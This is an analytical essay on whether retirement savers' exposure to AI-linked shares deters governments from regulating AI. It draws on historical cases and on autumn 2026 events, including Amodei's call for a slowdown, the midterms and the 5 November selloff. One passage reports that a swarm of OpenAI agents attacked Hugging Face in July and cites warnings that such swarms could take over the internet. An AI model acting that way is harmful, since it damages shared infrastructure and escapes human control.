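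Trump could also undo his decision with a post on social media, whereas a legislature has to pass a second law to repeal a safety law. This makes it harder for legislators to help savers afterwards, so they have more reason to think about them beforehand.

### What the Fed does when shares fall

The Federal Reserve's record is longer and easier to measure. A put is a contract that pays its owner when a price falls. Investors speak of a "Fed put" because they believe the central bank will cut interest rates when share prices drop, which limits their losses. Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen tested this belief in *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021).

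They first measured the return on American shares between scheduled meetings of the Fed's rate-setting committee, to see whether it predicted the committee's decisions. From the mid-1990s, falls predicted rate cuts, while rises had much less effect. A 10% fall between meetings was followed by a cut of about a third of a percentage point at the next meeting and roughly 1.3 points within a year. Few of the standard economic indicators predicted the Fed's decisions as well.

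A correlation like this could arise because both the Fed and investors were responding to the same bad news. So Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen also studied the committee's minutes and transcripts to see how its members talked about shares. The members mentioned the market often, mainly because they expected people who had lost money to spend less. To a lesser extent, they also used it as a sign of where the economy was heading. The Fed tended to cut its growth forecasts when the market fell, and the study found little evidence that it reacted more strongly than those forecasts justified.

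If a rule took 10% off the value of the ten largest companies, the S&P 500 would fall by 4%. On these estimates, a fall of that size is followed on average by a rate cut of about an eighth of a point at the next meeting and half a point within a year. The Fed might respond differently to a fall with such a narrow cause. But if it did cut rates, savers would recover some of their loss, and legislators would have slightly less reason to fear them.

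The Fed's behaviour is poor evidence of how legislators would treat savers, because their incentives differ. Members of the Fed's board serve terms of up to 14 years, and voters cannot remove them. Their legal task is to keep employment high and prices stable, and a crash matters to them because it reduces spending. They therefore have reason to care about how much money is lost, whoever loses it. A $100 billion cut in spending by the richest tenth of households affects the economy about as much as the same cut spread across all households. A legislator who counts votes should care much more about how many people lost money.

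Cutting rates is also the Fed's ordinary job, and few people object to it, so it is easier to defend than voting against a popular safety bill. But the study does suggest a rival to Lee's account, in which governments can end up supporting share prices because falls damage the economy, even if no saver has complained.

### China's technology crackdown

In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, the most of any share offering up to then. Over the next two years the government:

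- fined Alibaba, the online retailer that owned a third of Ant, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power;
- removed the ride-hailing company Didi's app from Chinese app stores days after Didi had listed in New York;
- forced companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits;
- limited children to three hours of online games a week.

Investors received almost no warning of the crackdown and no estimate of what it would cost them. The Hang Seng Tech index, which follows large Chinese technology companies listed in Hong Kong, lost about three-quarters of its value between February 2021 and October 2022. The crackdown caused only part of the fall. Rising American interest rates, Covid lockdowns and a threat to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges also contributed. Even so, the loss was far larger than any in the AT&T or tariff cases, and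 the government let it continue for well over a year.

The obvious explanation is that the Chinese Communist Party does not face competitive elections. A saver who lost money on Alibaba could not vote against the people responsible or easily organise a protest. The case therefore shows what a government can do when pressure from savers is weak, but not how strong that pressure is elsewhere.

Chinese savers also had less at stake than the size of the fall suggests. Most Chinese households keep their wealth in housing and bank deposits. The companies had listed in Hong Kong and New York, and foreign funds, including US state pension funds, owned much of their stock. Mainland residents needed at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts to buy through the official link with Hong Kong, and Alibaba wasn't available through it until 2024.

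The government behaved differently when ordinary people did own the shares. In the summer of 2015, prices on the mainland exchanges, where individuals did most of the trading, fell by about 30% in less than four weeks. Officials stopped new listings, barred large shareholders from selling for six months, and had state-backed institutions buy shares. Even a government without elections seems to worry about angry small investors, perhaps because it fears unrest. This comparison supports the constraint argument more than the crackdown contradicts it, although the 2015 measures were a rescue and the government had no regulatory aim to give up.

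Chinese officials began to ease their campaign against the technology platforms in March 2022, when a senior committee promised to support the markets and finish the campaign quickly. The Hang Seng Tech index rose 22% in a day, though it later fell to a new low. In July 2023 the authorities fined Ant about $1 billion and treated the matter as largely closed. By then economic growth was disappointing and urban youth unemployment was above 20%. Concern about jobs and investment is a likelier reason for the change than concern about retirement savings, as Lindblom's version of the argument would predict.

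### Rules that nobody proposed

In the American cases, officials were more likely to hold firm against warnings of losses than against losses people could already see. Congress passed the 1935 Act after savers had been told to expect ruin, and the Justice Department pursued AT&T for seven years against the advice of much of the financial press. The House's reversal in 2008 and the tariff pause both came within days of a steep market fall. If the pattern holds, savers will have more influence over whether a government keeps an AI rule after a crash than over whether it adopts the rule in the first place.

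Each case also has at least one good explanation that doesn't involve savers. Utilities paid for the 1935 campaign, the banking system was failing in 2008, and bond prices were falling in 2025. At the time of the two break-ups, the companies' shares were less widely held than AI-linked shares are now, but their holders were often more heavily invested in a single firm. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

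A deeper problem is that cases like these tend to become known because a government chose to fight. Under the constraint argument, savers usually win earlier, when a government drops an idea before proposing it. Historians write about the utility fight because Roosevelt chose to have it. If another president had dropped the idea after an adviser mentioned the shareholders, there would have been no bill, no telegrams and probably no books.

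Studying only the rules that governments proposed could badly understate savers' influence. Suppose officials think of 60 rules over several decades that would seriously hurt small shareholders. They quietly abandon 45 because of the likely losses, propose the other 15 and pass 12. Anyone who studies the proposals will find that 80% became law and conclude that savers hardly matter. In fact, only 20% of the original ideas became law, and concern about savers' losses stopped 45 of the 48 that failed.

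Private papers sometimes record rules that governments considered but never proposed. In January 1935, according to HistoryNet, Roosevelt and his advisers debated whether to restructure the holding companies or tax them out of existence, and some members of Congress wanted to nationalise the industry. Historians could search the records of such meetings for the options officials rejected and the reasons they gave. Researchers studying AI could compare early drafts of bills with the versions legislators introduced, or interview former staff about abandoned proposals. People may not admit that they gave up a safety rule to protect share prices, so notes from the time would be better evidence than later recollections.

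## Testing the argument on autumn 2026

AI-linked shares fell twice in the autumn of 2026 on news about limiting the industry. On 14 September they slipped after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. On 5 November they fell much further, two days after Americans had elected candidates who promised to restrict data centres. If savings make governments reluctant to regulate AI firms, falls like these should have three effects:

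1. Officials cite savings when they argue against limits.
2. Officials who proposed limits soften, delay or drop them.
3. Voters punish the politicians who proposed them.

Each predicted outcome could also have other causes, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as evidence. If an official decides against a rule and gives savers' losses as the reason, that is good evidence for the first prediction. An official who brings up 401(k)s after losing an election is weaker evidence, because they may only be looking for something to blame. A retreat supports the second prediction only if it follows the fall in share prices and the official had previously meant to go ahead. The third prediction requires that voters saw or expected the financial loss before they voted.

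### The call for slower development

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on Saturday 12 September 2026 asking for AI development to slow down. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), his two main reasons were that AI was becoming able to build the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

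Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX then backed him. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. Amodei proposed independent evaluators, coordination between companies and closer government oversight.

All of this concerned the pace of AI development, not the building of data centres. But companies that develop models more slowly need fewer chips, and on Monday 14 September Nvidia and other chipmakers fell by more than 3%. Meta and Alphabet, which buy chips, rose, and cybersecurity firms such as CrowdStrike gained 15% or more. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

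Savers with index funds would hardly have noticed. The typical saver aged 55 to 64 would have lost about $430 of her $107,269 even if all her American shares had fallen by 1%. Four days later the S&P 500 was still up 11% for the year, ABC News reported.

The mixed reaction also shows how hard it is to predict how a safety rule would affect an index fund. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that regulation could only benefit the large AI developers, because they can afford the safety teams and lawyers it requires. Investors in Meta and Alphabet may have agreed with him, or they may have liked the idea of the companies spending less on chips.

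### Trump's reasons for refusing

President Trump rejected a slowdown before the market had reacted to it. On Sunday 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He followed this on Monday with six posts on his social network, Truth Social, by the count in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). In the passages that news organisations quoted, he gave these reasons:

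- The danger is a hoax, like climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia.
- A slowdown would help China overtake the United States.
- The only guardrail AI needs is a strong and clever president, and his administration already has enough legal power over the companies.
- Strong regulation would bankrupt the companies that are asking for it.
- AI and data centres are the greatest engine of economic development in history, and Americans should not "kill the Golden Goose".

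Trump also claimed that Google wanted to build in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finnish data centres the week before, but Stan notes that Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

None of the quoted passages mentions share prices or retirement accounts. The bankruptcy argument comes closest, since shareholders lose their money when a company fails. Trump had used the phrase "Golden Goose" two weeks earlier when talking about jobs and investment in particular places, so he may not have meant the stock market. *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up 'Backwards'* (Herrington, 2026) reports that he warned on 31 August that towns which turned data centres away would end up poor. The same day, according to ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026), he said data centres would make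 communities "successful and rich". In both remarks he was making Lindblom's argument rather than Lee's.

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, lists a booming stock market among the things that draw Trump to AI, along with the race against China and the attention of technology bosses. But this is Basu's own explanation, and he does not quote Trump on it.

Trump talks about 401(k)s readily, so he would probably have cited savings in September if he had thought they were a strong argument against guardrails. It seems unlikely that he cared about savings but preferred to talk about China, as another politician might. *Trump Told You to Check Your 401(k)* (Mr. Earth Rebirth, 2026) reports that, at a rally shortly before the election, he told people to look at their accounts before voting and took credit for their balances. The source is a personal newsletter, but the boast resembles others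 he made that autumn.

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, while AI shares were rising, and he still opposed regulation when they fell. A defender of Lee can reply that officials are supposed to foresee losses, not wait for them. That is fair, but then Trump's stated reasons for opposing regulation are the best available evidence of what he foresaw, and they concern China, jobs and his own abilities.

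Vice President JD Vance gave a reason that conflicts with one of Trump's. Vance called the companies' proposals a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Regulation would then help their shareholders, whereas Trump thought it would ruin them. An administration that refused to regulate in order to protect share prices would need some view of whether a rule would raise or lower those prices.

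The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump also phoned Huang that Monday, while the Nvidia chief executive was on stage at a conference, and described efforts to slow AI as political or a Chinese scheme. International Business Times' *Trump Announces New 'AI Force', Maintains Pro-AI Stance Despite Warnings* (2026) reports that on 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force" and again dismissed the concerns as a hoax.

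His administration had, however, temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and in June Trump had ordered national-security agencies to develop tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The ban is consistent with the constraint argument, because savers had only indirect exposure to Anthropic. But the government was also in an open dispute with the company, which explains the ban without reference to savers.

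In Congress, some members suggested a "kill switch" for shutting off rogue AI, and others wanted a federal watchdog to set standards for vetting models. ABC News reported on 18 September that it was unclear whether any bill could pass both chambers and win Trump's support. House Speaker Mike Johnson sided with the president, while Democrats called on Congress to act. The former Democratic congressman Rahm Emanuel compared the situation to driving along a dark road with the headlights off and accused Trump of falling asleep, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He evidently expected to gain more than he lost by demanding action. The parties were divided and the president was opposed, so a bill could easily have stalled whatever happened to share prices, and the deadlock is weak evidence about savers' influence on Congress.

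### What voters chose

On 3 November Democrats won back both the House and the Senate. Palladino reports that voters in Texas, Georgia and New Mexico elected governors who had committed to some kind of slowdown or moratorium in data-centre building, and nearly every ballot measure calling for one passed.

The Texas result mattered most to the industry, because forecasters had expected the state to account for nearly half of the country's data-centre construction in 2028. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to pause new approvals until the state adopted stronger protections for local communities, according to *Trump's right about your 401(k). But hey, Thanksgiving gas may be cheaper* (Averre, 2026). Keisha Lance Bottoms had also called for a pause in Georgia, and Deb Haaland had backed a moratorium in New Mexico.

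These voters had some warning that their savings might suffer. Chip shares had dropped in September at the mere suggestion of slower development, and Trump had told people to think about their 401(k)s. They still voted for the limits, as polls had suggested they would.

But voters had other concerns. The war with Iran had pushed petrol to about $4.48 a gallon in September, and Averre writes that Americans had been saying for months that they worried more about everyday prices than about Wall Street. A Texan who voted for Hinojosa may have been thinking of fuel, electricity bills or water. At most, the governors' races show that promising to restrict data centres did not make these candidates lose.

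Ballot measures are clearer evidence of voters' views on data centres, because each covers only one question. But they are poor evidence of whether retirement savings influence votes, because a single local limit has almost no effect on the share price of a company like Nvidia. A voter can keep a data centre out of her own county and expect the companies to build it elsewhere.

The biggest problem is that the market's large fall came two days after the vote. The election could therefore test whether voters respond to a possible loss, but not how they respond to an actual one.

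### The fall of 5 November

Shares rose on Wednesday 4 November because investors were relieved that control of Congress was not in doubt, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). Oil fell by roughly 8% that day, on hopes that a Democratic Congress would push Trump to end the war. But on Thursday the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and Nvidia fell 9.3%.

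*Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that shares of CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, were down 9% on Thursday and about 18% over two days. They must therefore have lost about 10% on Wednesday, while the rest of the market was rising. Investors had apparently started to reprice the companies most dependent on construction a day before they repriced the others. An event study of Wednesday alone would have suggested instead that investors welcomed the election result.

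News reports gave very different totals for Thursday's loss. NPR put it at more than $2 trillion, Averre at roughly $2.5 trillion and Palladino at $3.2 trillion. The two lower figures refer to the companies in the Nasdaq, and Palladino's refers to the whole American stock market. Dividing each loss by the percentage fall gives a rough check:

- $2.5 trillion ÷ 5.5% = about $45 trillion for the Nasdaq
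- $3.2 trillion ÷ 4.4% = about $73 trillion for the whole market

Both totals are plausible. Oreskovic reported at midday that the Nasdaq alone had lost more than $3 trillion, when the index was down 5.2%. That would make the Nasdaq worth about $58 trillion, so his figure probably covers the wider market too. The totals also overlap, since both include Nvidia and Microsoft, so adding them together would count those companies twice.

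Retirement savers bore only a small part of the loss. Based on the weights used earlier, American defined-contribution plans hold about $6.4 trillion in American shares, so they lost about $280 billion on Thursday, less than a tenth of the $3.2 trillion total. Savers also have money in IRAs and pension funds, but most of the loss fell on wealthy individuals, foreign investors and other owners.

### How much of it was about regulation

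Investors and analysts mostly blamed the election. Dan Ives, an analyst usually optimistic about technology shares, estimated that companies would abandon at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the US, and that up to 20% would face a much longer wait for approval. He now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027, not 2028 or 2029. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, had said on Wednesday that building in the US was going to be harder and that every large cloud company was considering sites abroad.

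The pattern of losses fits this explanation. Micron and AMD, which make chips for data centres, were each down about 14% at midday, while Microsoft and Meta, which can earn money from software or advertising, were down 2.8% and 3.4%.

But AI shares were already falling. On Election Day the Nasdaq was more than 8% below its 6 October peak. On 29 October the Magnificent Seven lost nearly $1 trillion in value, according to Palladino, after Google, Amazon and Meta reported enormous spending on AI and a growing reliance on borrowing. Higher interest rates had also made that borrowing more expensive. When investors are this nervous, modest bad news can cause a large fall in share prices.

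Some of Thursday's losses had little to do with AI policy. Tesla and SpaceX fell especially sharply, partly because Musk had spent heavily on Republican candidates and investors feared that Democrats would now investigate his companies.

The election probably triggered the fall, and the earlier worries about debt and spending made it larger. If investors had worried only that Meta and Microsoft were wasting money on data centres, a limit on building them should have been good news for both companies. Instead, their shares fell, although less than the Nasdaq. No one has published an estimate that separates the election's effect from that of the earlier worries.

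Suppose, though, that the election caused the whole fall. Serious building limits had only been promised, so the fall reflects a change in the odds that they would be imposed. If investors thought the limits were 50% likely before the vote and 80% likely after it, a 4.4% fall implies that the limits themselves would take almost 15% off the S&P 500 (4.4 ÷ 0.3). The odds are guesses, but this is the first real event to suggest a loss as large as the one Lee's senator fears. Only someone with everything in the index would bear the full loss. The typical saver aged 55 to 64 would lose about 6% of her account on her American shares.

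Thursday's fall also provides some evidence on spillover, which had been largely guesswork. If only the ten largest companies had fallen, they would have had to lose 11% on average to bring the S&P 500 down by 4.4%. Nvidia lost 9.3%, and Microsoft and Meta much less, so many other shares must have fallen. If the ten lost 6% on average, the other shares in the index lost about 3.3%, more than half as much. Some of those belong to smaller AI firms, so unrelated companies fell by less than this. Even so, a limit on data centres seems able to hurt savers through their other shares as well as their AI-linked ones.

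### What savers lost

The typical saver aged 55 to 64 had about $43,000 in American shares and lost $1,900 on Thursday, or 1.8% of her whole account. At the average balance for her age, the loss was about $5,400. The hospital clerk, with $48,000 in an S&P 500 fund, lost $2,100, slightly more than in the imagined case of the safety-testing bill. The typical saver aged 25 to 34 lost about $450, which is less than a month of contributions, and the median American family lost less than $240.

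An older saver therefore lost more than twice the $860 she would lose if shares in the ten largest companies fell 5%, and just over a third of what she lost when Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025.

These sums help explain why savings would have so little influence on a local ballot measure. If companies abandon about 90 data centres, and that alone caused Thursday's fall, each one cost the typical older saver about $20. A voter who dislikes the noise or expects a higher electricity bill would gladly pay $20 once to keep a data centre away. But she also loses $20 for each of the other 89, which voters elsewhere turned down for the same reasons. Savers as a group could lose more than they wanted to, even though each local vote made sense to the people who cast it. But a governor of Texas could affect a large share of the national total with her decision alone.

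The loss was also easy to notice. Lee's argument seemed to depend on savers reading their statements, but on 5 November they could learn much of what they needed to know from the news. NPR told its audience that ordinary Americans owned AI shares through 401(k)s and pension funds. Averre told Newsweek readers that they could not demand restrictions on data centres and also expect AI companies' shares to keep rising.

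Someone who understands the connection may still want the restrictions. Palladino, who warns that savers could be left with the losses from the AI boom, called the election result an excellent outcome, partly because it might lead companies to build less.

### Who took the blame

On Wednesday, Trump celebrated Americans' growing retirement accounts. On Thursday, he wrote that 401(k)s had dropped and blamed Democrats. That weekend he called the election a "giant step back in history" and linked it to a $3 trillion stock market loss, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump links $3 trillion stock market loss to midterm election results* (2026) reports.

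On 22 November Trump (2026) went further, writing that the market had lost more than $6 trillion since the election, that this was entirely the Democrats' fault, and that things would get worse if they did not change quickly. This is the closest any official came to the mechanism Lee describes, because Trump was using investors' losses to press the Democrats to give up their policies. But he complained only of "Anti Growth" and "Retribution" policies and did not mention AI, data centres or any particular rule.

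The post also seems to exaggerate the damage. Trump said the Nasdaq had fallen 20%. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, briefly fell 20% below its record three days later. But the wider Nasdaq had already lost 8% by Election Day, and an index that goes from 8% below its peak to 20% below has fallen 13%. The rest of the loss came while Republicans still controlled Congress, as they would until January.

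Trump returned to the subject on 25 November. Fiallo (2026), in *Trump, 80, Spews Delusional Reason Markets Are Tanking*, describes him as still playing "the blame game". According to Mr. Earth Rebirth, Trump wrote that 401(k)s would be booming if he had been on the ballot, while analysts attributed that day's market drop to rising oil prices, high inflation and new tariffs that the administration had proposed on 14 trading partners.

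A saver who saw her balance fall in late November could therefore blame Democrats, data-centre limits, AI companies' debts, the war or the president's tariffs. The constraint argument works only if enough savers blame the limits. Trump's posts are a real version of the advertisement that a senator's opponent might run, but they name a party without mentioning the limits. They could turn savers against Democrats without making anyone less willing to restrict data centres.

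### The score by early December

| Prediction | After 14 September | After 5 November | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials cite savings | Trump gave other reasons | Trump cited 401(k)s repeatedly | Met in part |
| Proposals soften | Congress already looked deadlocked | The winners had yet to take office | Too early to tell |
| Voters punish proposers | No election yet | Voters had elected them before the fall | Failed for expected losses, untested for actual ones |

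The first prediction gets only partial credit because Trump already opposed AI regulation, so his position need not have come from concern about retirement savings. A Democrat who had promised to limit data centres and then cited 401(k)s as a reason to wait would be much better evidence.

The third result counts most against the strong version of the argument, because candidates who threatened a large part of the industry's plans won anyway, one of them in Texas. It is still consistent with the weak version, since some savers may have voted against these candidates to protect their accounts, though too few to defeat them.

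The governors will provide a harder test than the election did, because governments have more often given way to actual losses than to warnings. Hinojosa made her promise before savers lost money and has to carry it out afterwards. If she imposes a real pause while savers are still down, it will be hard to argue that retirement accounts amount to a veto. If she shortens the pause or exempts large projects, the reason could be savings, but it could also be companies' threats to move investment abroad.

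Comparing the states could help separate these explanations. A moratorium in New Mexico would barely affect Nvidia's share price, so protecting savers gives Haaland almost no reason to retreat. If she softens her plans as much as Hinojosa does in Texas, the likelier causes are lost jobs, lost tax revenue or lobbying. If only Hinojosa retreats, savings remain a possible explanation, and the timing matters. A retreat in the weeks after another steep fall would fit the constraint argument, but a retreat after AI shares had recovered would be hard to attribute to concern for savers.

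## Separating savings from lobbying, China and growth

If Hinojosa retreats in Texas, she will have heard from savers, data-centre developers, people worried about China and people worried about growth. Any of these groups could make a government hold back, and they usually push in the same direction. Looking at rules or places where they would disagree helps separate their influence.

### Lobbying and campaign money

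Companies can spend money to elect friendly legislators and frighten the others. Much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day, about $50 million of it to help Democrats.

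Not all of this money opposed regulation. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, his wife, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has received $40 million from Anthropic.

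The two networks fought hardest over one Democratic primary in New York City. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters disliked his policy.

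After that the networks became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount they spent on one of these races was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts that figure at $4.1 million and lists losses by other candidates backed by AI money in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. Public First's side did win a House seat in Colorado. Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours regulation, bought $2.5 million of advertisements against Republican senators in Ohio and Kansas. Both senators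 lost.

Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a good year for Democrats, so these results are weak evidence of how many votes the money changed. Money can also buy influence without deciding an election. White thinks donations to candidates in safe seats are meant to buy or reward loyalty.

The advertisements are more useful evidence about savings. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. One Leading the Future committee called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior", while another praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA". When groups did talk about AI, they raised issues other than savings. An early attack on Bores warned that his law would cost New York jobs. *Seven-figure blitz as GOP embraces push to compete with China* (Brennan, 2026) reports that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran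 a campaign about competing with China. None of the advertisements that these journalists describe mentions a 401(k). This is not a full check, but a researcher could search Google's public archive of political advertisements.

Campaign consultants normally test several messages and use the one that persuades the most voters. In 1935 the utility companies warned their shareholders that regulation threatened their investments. The AI groups could easily have afforded the same tactic but apparently preferred other messages. Perhaps they doubted that voters would respond to it, or thought any mention of AI would hurt their campaigns. Lee might answer that companies don't need to advertise a protection they already have. But if savers protected the AI companies that well, it is hard to see why the companies' owners and investors gave so much to politics.

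The clearest way to separate the effect of lobbying from that of savings is to look at rules that mainly affect privately held developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have large political budgets, but retirement accounts hold them only indirectly. If legislators resist a rule for those two companies as strongly as one for Nvidia, savings are probably not the reason. Researchers may not have long to use this test, because both companies are moving towards a stock-market listing.

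The midterms offer another way to separate savings from lobbying. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the crypto industry's power in Congress depends heavily on legislators' fear of its super PACs, and that its losses have reduced that fear. If the AI industry's political spending works the same way, members who kept their seats should become more willing to regulate AI in 2027, even though their constituents still own the same shares.

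### Competition with China

*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the American lead over China at six to nine months. On that estimate, a rule that delayed every new American model by a month would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead, and a year's pause would use up all of it. An official who believes this has a reason to reject a pause even if no American owns shares in AI firms.

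Officials very often cite the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI. Roll Call (2026) describes it as a favourite refrain of both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said that America must win. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that senators and industry witnesses frequently appealed to national rivalry. There does not seem to be a count of how often officials use each argument, but a researcher could easily make one by recording whether each speech in Congress against an AI rule mentions China, jobs, innovation or savings.

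Even a high count would not prove that China is the real motive, because national security sounds better as a reason than share prices. Private remarks are more revealing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China, and that the officials were blunter about it in private. If China had been an excuse for protecting savers, the officials should have talked more about savings when they were not being quoted by name. This is one account of one administration, but it counts against Lee.

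A bigger difficulty is that the China argument may itself be a product of lobbying. The same work quotes a critic who says that many of the people promoting the race stand to gain from it through investments and permissive rules. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Roll Call also notes that legislators use concern about China to justify very different positions, and that some think good rules would help the US stay ahead.

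Export controls are a better test than safety rules of whether competition with China or concern for savings drives policy, because they hurt American shareholders for the sake of that competition. In April 2025, days after suspending most of its tariffs, the Trump administration required Nvidia to obtain licences before selling its H20 chip to Chinese customers. The company announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and its shares fell about 7% the next day. If Nvidia made up 6% of the American shares held by the typical saver aged 55 to 64, that saver lost about $180. The administration's decision is consistent with putting competition with China ahead of protecting savers, although the loss may have been too small to deter an administration that wanted to protect them.

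It gave way in July, after Nvidia's chief executive had pressed for the change. Lobbying explains the reversal better than savings do, because the company's shares had more than recovered by then and savers had no losses to complain about.

### AI's part in economic growth

A government may also protect AI firms because it fears a recession. This is close to Lindblom's argument, and officials state it openly. A Senate Commerce Committee document quotes Vice President Vance's promise in Paris to encourage "pro-growth AI policies". The strength of this reason depends on how much of the growth comes from AI, and economists disagree widely about that.

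The estimate that AI accounts for about a third of American growth in 2026 comes from the Dutch bank ING. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, shows how much the estimate depends on definitions. His broadest measure includes medical instruments and photocopiers. He prefers a narrower one and subtracts imports from it, because a server made in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's output instead of America's. He rounds the result down to a third because some of the computers and software counted have nothing to do with AI.

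Josh Bivens is more sceptical in the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* Companies always buy some computers and software. This investment added about 0.4 percentage points to growth in an average year between 2007 and 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. Bivens attributes only the extra 0.35 points or so to AI, and suspects that imports offset a third or more of that.

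| What the estimate counts | Period | Share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| All information equipment, software and data centres (Knightley) | Year to mid-2026 | 50% |
| Computers and software only (Knightley) | Year to mid-2026 | 44% |
| The same, minus net technology imports (Knightley) | Year to mid-2026 | 36% |
| Investment above the 2007–2019 average, before imports (from Bivens's figures) | First half of 2025, against growth over the whole year | About 16% |

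Part of the gap comes from the dates, since AI spending kept growing after Bivens's figures end. The rest is mostly a disagreement about what companies would have bought without AI. If the economy is growing at 2.5% a year, Knightley's 36% comes to 0.9 points. Subtracting the 0.4 points that Bivens treats as ordinary leaves 0.5, or a fifth of growth. This figure is rough because the two use slightly different categories, but a fifth is probably a better guide than a third to how much growth the country would lose if the boom ended. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, goes further than Bivens, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying that AI investment added much less to growth in 2025 than people think, because so much of the equipment comes from abroad.

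Growth and savings overlap through the wealth effect, the extra spending of people whose investments have risen in value. *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* (Edwards, 2026) reports another estimate of a third of growth, but this one includes the wealth effect as well as AI investment. Bivens thinks the wealth effect has supported the economy more than the investment has. He calculates that if share prices fell from 40 times earnings to 30, households would lose about $10 trillion. At two cents of spending per dollar of wealth, they would spend $200 billion less a year, about 0.65% of GDP.

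An official who worries about that might, like the Fed, act even if shareholders had no votes. How far spending falls depends on who loses the money. Knightley cites a Federal Reserve paper, which estimated that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and everyone else about 7.5 cents. He assumes 1.5 cents overall.

An ordinary safety rule would have a tiny effect on consumer spending. A 5% fall in the value of the ten largest companies would wipe out $1.2 trillion. Even if American households owned all of it and cut their spending by two cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $24 billion less, which is under a tenth of 1% of GDP. A halt to data-centre building would do far more damage, because the investment itself would stop.

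A rule that drives construction abroad would separate concern about savings from concern about growth. If Meta builds in Finland instead of Texas, Texas loses jobs and the United States loses some growth, but Meta's shareholders may lose very little. Officials who fight such a rule as hard as one that lowers Meta's profits are probably protecting jobs and investment. Concern about growth should also be strongest where companies are building, while concern about savings should be strongest where many people have large retirement accounts, such as a suburb of well-off retirees with no data centre nearby.

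### Officials' own money and tax revenue

Some officials own AI shares themselves. Members of Congress may trade individual shares and must report trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days. *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (Tahoun and van Lent, 2019) found that members with money in financial companies were more likely to vote for the 2008 bank rescue. Researchers can separate this motive from concern for constituents by following legislators who sell their AI shares, since their voters' exposure stays the same. Self-interest can also favour regulation. *AI leaders find message for Trump* (Crilly, 2026) reports that industry leaders who wanted guardrails decided to tell the president that his billions were in danger without them.

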